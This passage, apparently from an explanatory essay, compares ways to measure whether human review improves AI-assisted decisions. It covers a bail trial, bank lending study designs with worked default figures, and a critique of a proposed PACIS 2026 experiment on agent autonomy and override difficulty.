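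The formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The judge alone was clearly preferable to the formula alone if unnecessary cash bail did at least 1.78 times as much harm as releasing someone who was then arrested again. The results were inconclusive at lower ratios, and they did not show the formula to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

Llama 3, an open language model that received the same information as the formula, was also harsher than the judge. That model is several generations old, and these were interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. The evidence in favor of the human judge therefore comes from comparisons with two weak alternatives. Still, the study compared a hybrid with an AI without letting the AI decide any cases, in a high-risk setting where full autonomy would have been unacceptable.

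A bank would have to check four assumptions before copying the method. First, the cases that come with a recommendation must be chosen at random, or at least in a way unrelated to the outcome once researchers account for the recorded facts. Second, every type of case must have some chance of coming with a recommendation and some chance of coming without one. Third, an officer's experience with one file must not affect how they handle the next, which is doubtful if officers learn from the AI or fall behind. Fourth, applicants must not know whether the officer saw a recommendation, or must not react if they do know. This last assumption rules out the acceptance account in advance, so a bank that wants to measure trust needs the separate test with offer letters.

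The method also handles only yes-or-no decisions, whereas the Zhejiang officers changed the size, price and term of loans. Size matters because a borrower who repays €50,000 might default on €200,000. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest that the method could be extended to decisions with more than two options.

### Audits, strict officers and staggered changes

To get a single figure for full autonomy instead of a range, a bank has to find out or assume whether refused applicants would have repaid. Under the assumption in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded facts, and every type of applicant has some chance of approval. The first part fails if officers use facts that nobody recorded, and the bank is then left with a range. This is a problem for research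 on review, because unrecorded facts are the main reason to expect that officers help.

Other designs supply some of the missing outcomes, or avoid the need for them, each at the price of an assumption.

| Design | What it compares | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Officers' decisions and the AI's unused ones | Refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same recorded facts |
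| Random audit | A random sample of decisions and the best available answer | The audit's answer is right, and being audited doesn't change behaviour |
| Strict and lenient officers | Loans that only lenient officers approve | Random assignment, and strict officers approve nobody whom lenient ones refuse |
| Staggered change | Branches that have switched and branches that have not | Without the switch, both would have changed by the same amount |
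| Cut-off | Cases just below and just above a limit for automation | Nobody can move a case across the limit |

An *audit* of approved loans can have experts re-examine a random sample. Even an expert can only guess whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the surest way to audit refusals is to grant some of the loans. In the example above, out of 10,000 applicants, officers who saw the recommendation would refuse about 600 whom the AI would have approved. If the bank lends to a random 80 of those 600 and eight default, the audit costs €288,000, and the 95% interval for the default rate runs from about 5% to 19%. That range includes 12%, the rate at which the two arrangements earn the same, so the bank would have to lend to more of the 600 to find out which earns more. Such an audit is much cheaper for small loans, and impossible for a software change that might take down a payment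 service.

The design with *strict and lenient officers* uses existing differences in how readily officers approve loans. Suppose a firm assigns applications to officers at random, as the Zhejiang lender does. Per 1,000 applications, lenient officers approve 800, of which 40 default, and strict officers approve 700, of which 25 default. The extra 100 loans add 15 defaults. With the same loss per default and profit per good loan as before, these loans lose money, and would also do so if an AI approved them. The comparison provides no evidence about applicants whom every officer refuses.

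It also fails if officers differ in more than strictness. A strict officer who knows the building trade may approve a roofer whom a lenient colleague would refuse, and then the extra 100 loans are not all loans that strict officers would have refused. If officers also set loan terms and the lenient ones lend larger amounts, their borrowers may default because of the amount. The Zhejiang lender's random assignment is therefore less useful for this purpose than it first appears.

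In a *staggered change*, a bank automates some branches in March and the rest in September. If serious errors rise from 2.0% to 2.6% in the early branches and from 2.0% to 2.4% in the others before they automate, the estimated effect of automation is 0.2 percentage points, the difference between the two increases. The estimate is wrong if managers first automated branches where they expected trouble or where business was about to improve. Choosing the order at random removes most of this risk and costs almost nothing. The Zhejiang lender changed its evaluation policy for all officers on the same day, so there were no unchanged branches for comparison.

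A *cut-off* can substitute for random assignment. If a bank automates loans up to €50,000 and has officers review larger ones, researchers can compare loans just below and just above that amount, since a loan of €49,000 is otherwise much like one of €51,000. But staff may adjust a loan to keep it on the side they prefer, much as the American underwriters did with their employer's loan limit. An unusually large number of loans just below the cut-off would suggest that the loans on the two sides are no longer alike.

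None of these designs varies review effort by itself. But a firm that can't randomise autonomy can nearly always randomise the length of reviews, since a person makes every decision anyway. It can then learn how review length affects human–AI decisions, and use one of the designs above to estimate how well the AI would decide alone.

### The experiment proposed at PACIS 2026

*Calibrating Human Control in Agentic AI* (Haq and Chiu, 2026), presented at the information systems conference PACIS, proposes an online experiment in which participants will sort customer-support tickets with the help of an AI agent. The experiment will vary the agent's autonomy, how openly it shows its uncertainty, and how difficult it is to override, with two levels of each. Each participant will experience one of the eight combinations.

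Haq and Chiu predict that the three features will jointly affect *reliance calibration*, or how well people's trust in the agent matches the trust it deserves. They also expect oversight to require effort from users but teach them something, and these two effects together should shape how resilient users feel when they work with AI.

Varying how hard it is to override a proposal would be a useful addition to the studies described so far, because it changes the reviewer's authority in small steps. An officer who must fill in a form to change a proposal still has the final say, but may use it less. The experiment could also show whether reviewers learn more when they put in more effort, which is relevant to the fear that they lose their skills.

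The experiment would leave the main question open, though. People can still review the agent's actions, so there is no group in which the AI's decision takes effect without review. The experiment measures people's reliance, effort, learning and sense of resilience, all of which could improve without reducing a firm's losses. Testing an agent that shows its uncertainty is also different from testing one whose error rate nobody knows. The design doesn't vary how serious a mistake is or how the whole system is supervised, and a ticket in the wrong queue usually causes a delay.

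Testing the predicted joint effect also requires a large sample. For 80% power, a study needs about 126 participants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two halves of its sample. It needs about 2,000 to detect a three-way interaction in which the eighth combination of conditions differs by half a standard deviation from what the other seven would suggest.

Two changes would bring the experiment closer to measuring $D$. If the researchers know the right queue for each ticket and log the agent's proposals, they can score the agent alone without recruiting more participants. They could also attach a large penalty to errors on a random subset of tickets and tell participants which ones, which would randomise the risk as well as the form of control. Neither the bank's trial nor the designs for firms that can't randomise autonomy can randomly assign risk to real loans.
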